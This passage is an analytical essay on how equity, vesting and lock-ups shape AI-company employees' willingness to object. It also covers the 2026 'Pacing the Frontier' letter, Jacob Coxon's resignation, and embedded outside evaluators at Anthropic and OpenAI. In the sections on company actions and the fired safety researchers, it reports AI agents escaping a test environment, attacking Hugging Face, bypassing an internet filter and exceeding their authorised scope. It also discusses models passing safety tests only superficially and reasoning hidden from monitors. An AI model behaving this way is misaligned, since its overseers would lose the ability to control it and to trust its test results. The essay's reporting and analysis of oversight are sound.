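The average is misleading because early employees hold far more. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 600 employees each held more than $100 million and that 96% of the staff held over $1 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested equity. Both estimates come from models because Anthropic did not disclose what individual employees own.

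### Three researchers with $6 million

The people and numbers here are invented. Ana joined an AI company ten months ago and received $6 million in shares, which vest over four years. The first quarter of them vests in two months. Ben has sold $6 million of vested shares and has none left. Clara still holds $6 million of vested shares. All three want the company to delay a model for more safety testing, which would reduce the share price by 10%.

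| Researcher | Loss from resigning today | Loss from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, $6 million unvested | $6 million | Up to $600,000, if she stays until all her shares vest |
| Ben, $6 million already sold | Nothing | Nothing |
| Clara, $6 million vested and unsold | Nothing | $600,000, whether or not she resigns |

Ana would keep $1.5 million in shares by waiting two months to resign. If the rest of her grant vests monthly over the next three years, waiting another two months after that would bring her only $250,000. She has the strongest reason to stay quiet just before her first instalment. If her shares had vested monthly from her first day, as they might at a company without a cliff, she would already own $1.25 million of them, and waiting two months would add $250,000.

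The $6 million overstates what Ana would lose, because most of it is pay for work she has not yet done. If a competitor offered her $4 million in shares for the same years, moving would cost her $2 million. She would lose the full amount only if she took a job without equity, for instance at a university or non-profit.

Clara could resign without losing any shares, but she has a financial reason to oppose the delay she wants. That reason is weaker than the table suggests if she is only deciding whether to sign a petition. If her signature raises the chance of the delay by one percentage point, her expected cost is $6,000. Executives face a much larger cost because they make the decision and usually own more shares. A founder with $19 billion in shares would lose $1.9 billion on paper.

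### How unvested shares affect resignations

The best evidence that unvested equity keeps people in their jobs comes from ordinary companies. In *The Option to Quit*, Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) studied firms that gave their staff large stock option grants. Fewer employees left in the years just after a grant, but departures rose in the third year by about as much as they had fallen, so the options apparently delayed resignations without preventing them.

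Delaying a resignation can matter a lot in AI, where a company may release several models in a year. An employee who waits two years for shares to vest before resigning in protest may be objecting to a system that is already obsolete. Others may use the time to persuade colleagues, so staying longer is not always a loss for safety.

The rise in Anthropic's share price also made resigning more expensive. RSUs worth $2 million to an employee at the April price would have been worth $6.4 million at the listing price without any further grant, and a competitor would have had to offer over three times as much to match them.

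Some employees leave even when they could lose their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares had vested. Employees who wanted to resign but stayed for their shares are much harder to find, because they have little reason to say so publicly.

### The interest in a higher share price

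Companies may benefit from giving shares to people who know about misconduct. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, found that firms granted more stock options to ordinary employees while misstating their accounts. Of these firms, those that granted more were less likely to face allegations from whistleblowers. The options could have discouraged whistleblowing by giving staff a stake in the share price, by making them afraid of losing unvested equity, or both. The study is about accounting fraud, which most employees recognise as wrong. A decision to release a model early is easier to defend, so shares might influence employees' opinions about it even more.

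The timing of vesting also matters. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, found that companies' investment grew more slowly when a lot of the chief executive's equity was about to vest. An executive who can soon sell has a reason to put off spending that lowers short-term profits. If AI researchers behave similarly, their interest in avoiding a fall in the share price should be greatest just before they can sell.

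Staff who own shares also have a reason to prevent accidents that would damage the company, such as a theft of its models. But the incentive is too weak for the most serious risks. Suppose an early release would raise the value of Clara's shares from $6 million to $6.6 million, but with probability *p* would cause an accident that made them worthless. She gains financially on average if:

$6.6 million × (1 − *p*) > $6 million

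This is true for any *p* below about 9%. If Clara considered only money, she would therefore favour a release with a 5% chance of destroying the company. She can lose at most $6 million, however many other people the accident harms.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock-market filing to mean that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its competitors if that plan fails. If he is right, the staff's wealth depends on the development that many of them fear most.

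However, owning shares did not stop everyone at Anthropic from speaking out. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead safety research teams there, publicly agreed with some of his warnings while the company was preparing to list its shares, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Both probably had a lot of money at stake, although neither published his holdings.

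On the first day of trading, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The training delay he announced later that month is consistent with that promise, but it is a fairly weak test of it, since shareholders may not lose much from the delay.

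### What staff do after selling

Selling shares should make people's decisions about leaving depend more on their beliefs, whatever those are. Ben can afford to resign, but the money does not give him a reason to. He might stay because he likes the work, or leave to start a competitor that makes the race between AI companies worse.

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that listed on the stock market with others that had planned to list but withdrew. After listing, companies lost many skilled inventors but also attracted new ones, and the inventors who stayed produced less valuable patents. Those who left may have done so because they were newly rich and felt free to go, or because the companies had become less interesting places to work.

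Anthropic's staff will be a good test of this in 2027. Few could have sold much before the listing, because the 2025 sale was limited to $2 million per person and the April tender offer was small compared with what staff still owned. Someone who sold $6 million of shares in April gave up shares worth $19.2 million at the November price.

Their money could also help other people object. A few wealthy former employees could pay for legal advice for whistleblowers, or support researchers who forfeit shares by resigning. Replacing Ana's whole grant would cost $6 million, and Hill's estimates suggest that hundreds of Anthropic employees could afford that.

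### Pledges to give shares away

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropy. The pledged shares are worth roughly $110 billion at the listing price. The company told investors that the pledges are voluntary and that the founders can revoke them, according to IBTimes UK.

Anthropic also encourages its employees to donate. Mint reports that people who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company will add three times as much. Those who joined later can pledge up to a quarter, which the company will match one to one. The company has separately put about 847 million shares into a public benefit fund. These were 5% of the company in June and would have been worth about $70 billion at the listing price.

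Employees who plan to give away much of their wealth should be less influenced by personal greed. But the pledges also tie their charitable plans to the company's success. Suppose Clara joined Anthropic before May 2024 and pledges half of her $6 million in shares. With the match, $12 million in shares goes to charity. A 10% fall in the price would cost her $300,000 instead of $600,000, but it would cost the charity $1.2 million if it still held all the shares.

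A selfish employee would therefore mind the delay less after making the pledge, but an altruistic one could mind it more, because someone who expects the donation to save lives or fund AI safety research can see a higher share price as a moral good. Shaya Zarkesh described similar reasoning about keeping Anthropic ahead of its competitors. Charities could reduce the problem by selling donated shares quickly and investing the money elsewhere.

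Donors can also sometimes keep control of the shares they give away. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

### Selling shares after a listing

Staff of a newly listed company usually agree to a lock-up, a period when they may not sell their shares. Anthropic's lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most shareholders and up to 365 for the founders and the largest holders. Staff other than the founders could still sell 10% of their holdings on the first day, and may sell up to another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* calculates that up to 316 million shares became available on the first day, which would have been worth about $26 billion at the listing price.

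Employees who resign keep their vested shares but remain subject to the lock-up, so leaving does not let them sell sooner. A lock-up therefore extends people's interest in the share price without adding to the cost of leaving. If staff are most sensitive to the price just before they can sell, as the research on chief executives suggests, the critical months at Anthropic are the first half of 2027, when the company is due to decide whether to resume training its next generation of models.

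After these first two opportunities, most employees will have to fix the number of shares, the price and the date of any sale at least 30 days in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Many will have to wait 60 days. Someone who decides to resign and publish a damaging account of the company therefore can't quickly sell their shares first.

This arrangement may also help staff find out what their company is doing. Listed companies often restrict sensitive information so employees cannot trade on it. A financial adviser to Anthropic employees told Business Insider that preset sales could make it easier for executives to discuss such information with staff.

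### Votes and duties to shareholders

Listing on the stock market has not given outside investors control of Anthropic. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors who dislike a delay cannot vote the management out, but they can sell their shares, which lowers the price and hurts staff who still own some.

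Anthropic has also created a special class of shares that gives its employees a vote on a few matters. OpenAI's employees had no such formal vote in 2023, but Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's employees could use theirs to help the founders overrule the Trust, which is supposed to protect the mission. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that the employees' vote depends on the founders staying. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the employees' voting shares disappear.

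Anthropic's directors do not have to maximise profit. The company is a public benefit corporation, so they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). This gives them a legal defence if a shareholder complains about an expensive delay.

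A public listing could also give employees a way to sue over recklessness. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a private public benefit corporation need at least 2% of its shares to sue directors for failing to balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the public and others the company affects. Once the company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough, and many Anthropic employees now own that much. Employees who sued would probably lose, because courts give directors wide latitude over informed decisions in which they have no personal interest. But a lawsuit could make internal documents public.

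### Disclosure and whistleblowers

A listed company must publish regular accounts and tell investors about important risks. The risk warnings in Anthropic's filing fill about 94 pages and include the possibility of an AI catastrophe that the company could not insure against. Investors and regulators could take the company to court if it made false or misleading statements about such risks.

Listing on a stock exchange also protects employees, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies to retaliate against people who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, even if they report it only to a manager. Anthropic's staff now have this protection, but OpenAI's generally will not until it lists. Staff at both companies can report violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as OpenAI whistleblowers did in 2024. If a report leads to penalties of more than $1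 million, the person who made it can receive 10% to 30% of the money, which for some employees could make up for the shares they lose.

However, these laws protect investors from deception, and a company can take enormous risks without deceiving anyone. The more dangers Anthropic lists in its filings, the harder it is to claim that it misled its shareholders. Take the engineer whose employer starts a training run before finding out why the last model evaded monitoring. Securities law would probably help only if the company had told investors that it understood the problem, or that it would never start a run with such a problem unexplained.

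## The 2026 letter on pacing AI and Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI. Six weeks later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before any of his shares vested, and his warning became national news. The companies acted more cautiously that summer and autumn. They paused some training, shelved a model and promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. But some of these steps came before Coxon resigned, and most of the later ones had other likely causes, such as security failures and government pressure.

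### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They said society might need more time, but that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development (full text in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Such tools would presumably include ways to check that a competitor or a foreign government had slowed down.

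The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It made no demand of the companies, set no deadline and did not mention extinction. Some press coverage overstated what it requested. CNN's Hadas Gold, for example, wrote that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development.

People with quite different views could therefore sign the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and thought companies had to coordinate to slow down. His colleague Micah Carroll could imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's work on strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. So the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many employees wanted a pause in July.

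Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. He also complained that the phrase "emerging risks" would make the public think of recent hacking incidents, while many signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but thought this was a reasonable compromise to get so many senior signatures.

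### Who signed, and how independent they were

The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz reported 1,224 the next day, Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* more than 1,290, and Willison 1,324 by 2 August. Publicity after the launch added only about 17% to the initial count, and the organisers had recruited everyone else beforehand.

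On the first evening, Andrew Trask counted 546 signatories from Anthropic (9.8% of its employees on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (1.9%). Support among researchers was probably higher, since the LinkedIn figures include people in sales, law and other departments. Still, these shares are far below the 97% of OpenAI's staff who threatened to leave in 2023.

Many senior managers signed the letter, including Dario Amodei, four other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told journalists on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

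This makes the letter weak evidence of pressure on employers. Employees take little risk by signing something their chief executive has signed or endorsed. In 2024, all four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter withheld their names, whereas in 2026 the company's head of safety and its chief research officer signed openly. Unlike the earlier letter, which asked companies to give up some control over what staff could say, "Pacing the Frontier" asked nothing of them.

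Altman claimed only that OpenAI had helped with the wording, so staff may still have started the letter. They may have accepted softer language to win over executives, or chosen it themselves to get as many signatures as possible. Either way, the letter made it easier for staff to say publicly that AI might have to slow down, because their managers had said so too.

The United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The talks could eventually produce the tools the letter's signatories asked for, but the two governments had plenty of other reasons to discuss AI.

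### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry, so no competitor gained from his departure.

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to The Next Web, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) adds that he thought the companies were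 too focused on beating each other.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he had left two months before any of his equity vested. Staying those two months would have taken him almost to the company's stock-market listing. He was responding to some people's suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to make them seem more powerful.

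His colleagues' response may have mattered as much as his own post. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with some of his warnings, as Nolan reported, and stayed at Anthropic. Anthropic could have replied that a young pretraining researcher did not know enough about its safety work, but that would have been much less convincing after two people who led such work had supported him.

The Irish Times reports that one Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public". Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that week that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch, who was still at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. This resembles Hirschman's account of East Germany, where people who left encouraged those who stayed to protest.

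However, Coxon made no specific demand of Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he called on other staff to rethink their work. His resignation had force because of the publicity, since Anthropic lost only one researcher in September from a workforce of more than 5,000. If many others had followed him out, the company would have had a serious problem.

### Why this resignation spread

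Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios, and more than 170 million by the following week, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A view means only that X displayed the post, so fewer people will have read it. But CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him, and members of Congress discussed his resignation.

Fortune (2026) points out that more senior people had given warnings similar to Coxon's at least four times since 2023. William Saunders's 2024 Senate testimony was about as clear as Coxon's post, so clarity alone cannot explain the difference.

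Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 had less effect, perhaps because his reasons were difficult to turn into a demand that the company slow down. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from AI and from "a whole series of interconnected crises". Gizmodo noted that he referred readers to a book whose subtitle mentions "CosmoErotic Humanism". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Her complaint was more specific, but it was about the company's business model, and she did not suggest that lives were in imminent danger.

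The summer's events probably made the largest difference. By September the public had been reading for weeks about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, so a warning about losing control of AI no longer sounded like science fiction. Understanding AI also mentions existing anger about data centres, which gave politicians another reason to criticise AI companies.

Coxon's financial sacrifice cannot explain how his post first spread, because the post was already very popular when Axios reported that he had given up his shares. The report may have helped to keep people interested. Luck must also have played a part, as it does with anything that spreads on social media. David Robinson resigned in October, when AI risk was already national news and it was too late to influence the pledges companies had made in September.

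If executives cannot predict which resignation will become a scandal, each one becomes more threatening. In the first worked example, forty objectors each had a 0.2 chance of leaving, and the expected loss of $160 million was too small to stop a launch that would cost $300 million to delay. Now suppose that each person who leaves has a 5% chance of causing a scandal like Coxon's, which would cost the company $1 billion. Each of the forty then has a 1% chance of resigning and causing one:

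chance of at least one scandal = 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

This raises the expected loss by about $330 million, to $490 million, so the company waits. The numbers are invented, and a second scandal would probably cost less than the first. But the example shows how a few angry departures could matter to a company that can easily afford to replace everyone who leaves.

### What the companies did, and when

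In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week later, Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). "Pacing the Frontier" appeared between the two announcements.

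OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed some of their reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, connects the slowdowns to misbehaviour by the companies' models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in training aimed at deployment, and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. Anthropic published that account on 31 August, while Coxon still worked there.

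| Date in 2026 | What companies did | Timing relative to Coxon's post | Other likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations | Before | Their models had broken into outside systems |
| August | Both companies paused some reinforcement learning | Before | The same incidents |
| 12 September | Amodei called for slower progress and promised embedded evaluators; Altman promised to match this | Four days after | The incidents, the July letter and pressure from politicians |
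| Late September | OpenAI paused training and other work with tools for its most capable models | About two weeks after | An agent had evaded internet restrictions |
| 28 September | Reports said OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Three weeks after | Internal safety tests |
| 15 October | Anthropic gave METR employee-like access | Five weeks after | The September pledge and the White House Accord |
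| 16 November | OpenAI named four outside assessors | Ten weeks after | The White House Accord and other political pressure |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay in pretraining | Twelve weeks after | Outside critics and the company's own concerns about security |

Staff may have privately encouraged the summer pauses. The Irish Times reports that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met after the Hugging Face attack to discuss what to do, and that many agreed AI development was moving too fast. But a company whose agents have just attacked another business has strong legal and commercial reasons to stop and investigate, whatever its staff think.

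OpenAI's later decisions were among the most costly on the list, but they are hard to attribute to Coxon. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traces the September pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, but the Associated Press connected it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Employees presumably ran those tests and reported the results, but this is ordinary safety work that can be explained without a public protest.

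### Did Coxon cause the September pledges?

The pledges of 12 September are the most plausible example of Coxon's influence. In a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed three steps: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. Altman promised the same day to match it, while Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the call for caution.

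The essay came out four days after Coxon's post, in a week when AI workers were urging executives to pause. Altman told a staff meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. The timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence, since executives were answering questions their employees had just raised.

But in July, before Coxon resigned, Amodei had signed a letter about pacing AI. He could have written the essay in four days or started it weeks earlier. Staff were asking for a pause, but his main promise was outside evaluation, which Anthropic was already doing on a smaller scale. In May, METR (2026) had published a review of the company's analysis of risks from automated AI research.

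Coxon therefore probably affected the timing of the pledges, and perhaps their public tone, more than their content. His resignation may also have persuaded executives that inaction would lead more employees to leave, but only the executives' private messages could confirm this.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic began to carry out its pledge on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

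METR could publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. The company could remove narrowly defined information, but METR could publicly question the redactions. Anthropic had previously been less willing to give up control. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant influence over what outside reviewers published. The companies still choose their evaluators, so METR might worry about losing its access if it is too critical.

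Anthropic's other arrangements were at an earlier stage. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, had narrower access and needed approval to publish. Accenture's AI business was developing a separate programme with Anthropic. Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face, one victim of the summer's break-ins, about becoming an evaluator.

METR's major report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, does not show that the company had kept its September promise. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the work began well before the pledge and was separate from it. METR's report does illustrate what deep access can reveal. METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving around twice as fast as a year earlier.

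The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. Some weaker evidence came from informal polls and interviews, in which staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

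METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check much of the reasoning. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify, but said that explaining the acceleration could help other companies go faster. He may be right, though Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep the details secret. METR could still state its conclusions and tell readers that much of the evidence was missing.

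### What OpenAI gave its evaluators

OpenAI took longer and promised less. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. The company offered them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needed. Many safety researchers thought these terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September.

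METR's main task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says that METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine versions of the model saved during training. A second assessment, of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models, had only preliminary agreement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

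The other agreements were also limited. Apollo planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models might secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour like deception and manipulation. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work.

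These terms matter for employees because an evaluator working on site could hear their concerns early and compare them with internal records. The right-to-warn signatories had wanted staff to be able to take concerns to a suitable independent organisation. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

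Suppose an OpenAI engineer believes a monitoring system is missing dangerous behaviour. If the engineer is not on the approved list, asking Apollo for help would reveal their identity to the company. Even if OpenAI allowed the conversation, Apollo could publish what it learned only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something. That puts some pressure on the company, but few worried employees would find this arrangement reassuring.

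Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no established standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to work more closely with them over time.

OpenAI had not met Altman's promise by December, but it had allowed considerably more outside scrutiny than in August. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and another outside researcher spent six days on site, at most 18 working days in total. Apollo's six people will spend more than 20 times as many working days there if they work full time for four months.

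Staff pressure is only one possible reason. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 loss-of-control incidents. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI mentioned the Accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

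### Did executives promise only what suited them?

A sceptic could say that staff gave executives cover for things they already wanted. Amodei had long supported regulation, and "Pacing the Frontier" let him ask for government help without slowing Anthropic down. A promise to slow down only if competitors do the same can also cost almost nothing:

expected cost of the promise = chance that competitors agree × cost of slowing down together

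Suppose slowing down together would cost a company $200 million, and its managers think there is a 5% chance that competitors will agree. The expected cost of promising to slow down if competitors do is then $10 million. If slowing down alone would cost $1 billion, the company can make itself look responsible with a promise whose expected cost is 1% of that amount.

METR's November findings partly support the sceptic. Anthropic finished training one internal model in August or September and another in September or October, around the time its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. This did not break the September pledge, because he had not promised that Anthropic would slow down on its own, but it shows that the essay required little immediate change from the company.

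Conditional promises can still be useful, though. If two companies would each prefer to slow down together but fear being left behind, both have to say so before they can reach an agreement. Employees who made their executives say it publicly may have helped, even if nothing changed that month. And if executives wanted to slow down but were afraid of their investors, pressure from staff could have made a difference by giving them an excuse.

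Some of the promises were also unconditional. Anthropic gave METR access a month before OpenAI announced its own assessors, and the delay in November applied to Anthropic's own training. A sceptic could answer that neither was much of a sacrifice. METR's finding that progress had doubled may even have pleased prospective investors two weeks before the listing. A report advising Anthropic to stop a valuable training run would test the arrangement better.

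Because Altman had publicly promised employee-like access, journalists and researchers could compare OpenAI's terms with his pledge and ask why the terms were narrower. OpenAI's staff can do the same, although the company's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn may have made some of them reluctant.

An agreed slowdown would also require evaluators to judge whether each company was complying, which they may not yet be able to do reliably. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warned that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models would try to undermine human control. A company's models might pass its safety tests only because training had taught them to.

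## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and the attempts to organise staff

One way to catch a model that has only learned to pass its safety tests is to read the reasoning it writes down as it works. In 2026 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, argued against building models whose reasoning people cannot read. OpenAI fired all three around the start of October and accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. Some AI workers were already trying to organise across companies. The firings gave them a new grievance but also reminded them of the risk of speaking out.

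### What the three had argued for

In late 2024 OpenAI released a new kind of model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. This text, called the chain of thought, can show that a model is planning something it should not. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging companies to preserve this source of evidence. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

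Models that could do more of their thinking without writing it down would remove much of that evidence. One design that might allow this, the looped transformer, runs the same layers of the network several times before producing any text. In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing more opaque models of this general kind. If one company gained an advantage from such a model, its competitors would have a strong reason to copy it.

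Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

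Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He worried that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property away from outsiders. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the records, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's chat system and on the encrypted app Signal. Jacob Coxon later said METR's report had shocked him, and he resigned from Anthropic within days of reading it.

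Wang had signed the July letter on pacing AI. She and her two colleagues credit her with coining the word "pacing" in this sense.

### The leak investigation

On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report confused, though he worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak.

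Security staff called the three researchers into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. It gave each a different reason, according to the researchers' accounts in Hindustan Times and in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

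| Researcher | Reason the researcher was given | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

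The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its models' reasoning readable, continue working with outside evaluators, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

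OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the company had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns and agreed that companies should preserve the ability to monitor their models, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in dealing with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals and that OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself. She did not explain what Wang had done wrong.

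### Why the dispute is hard to settle

All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. OpenAI did not publish evidence against them when it defended the dismissals. It may have had a legitimate reason, since describing the leak in detail could reveal more confidential information.

OpenAI also had a genuine need to keep the architecture of its models secret. When Anthropic gave METR wide access to its systems two weeks later, it too excluded its models' architecture because of the risk of leaks. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders also cited the researchers' use of disappearing messages, which may have erased records that could have cleared them.

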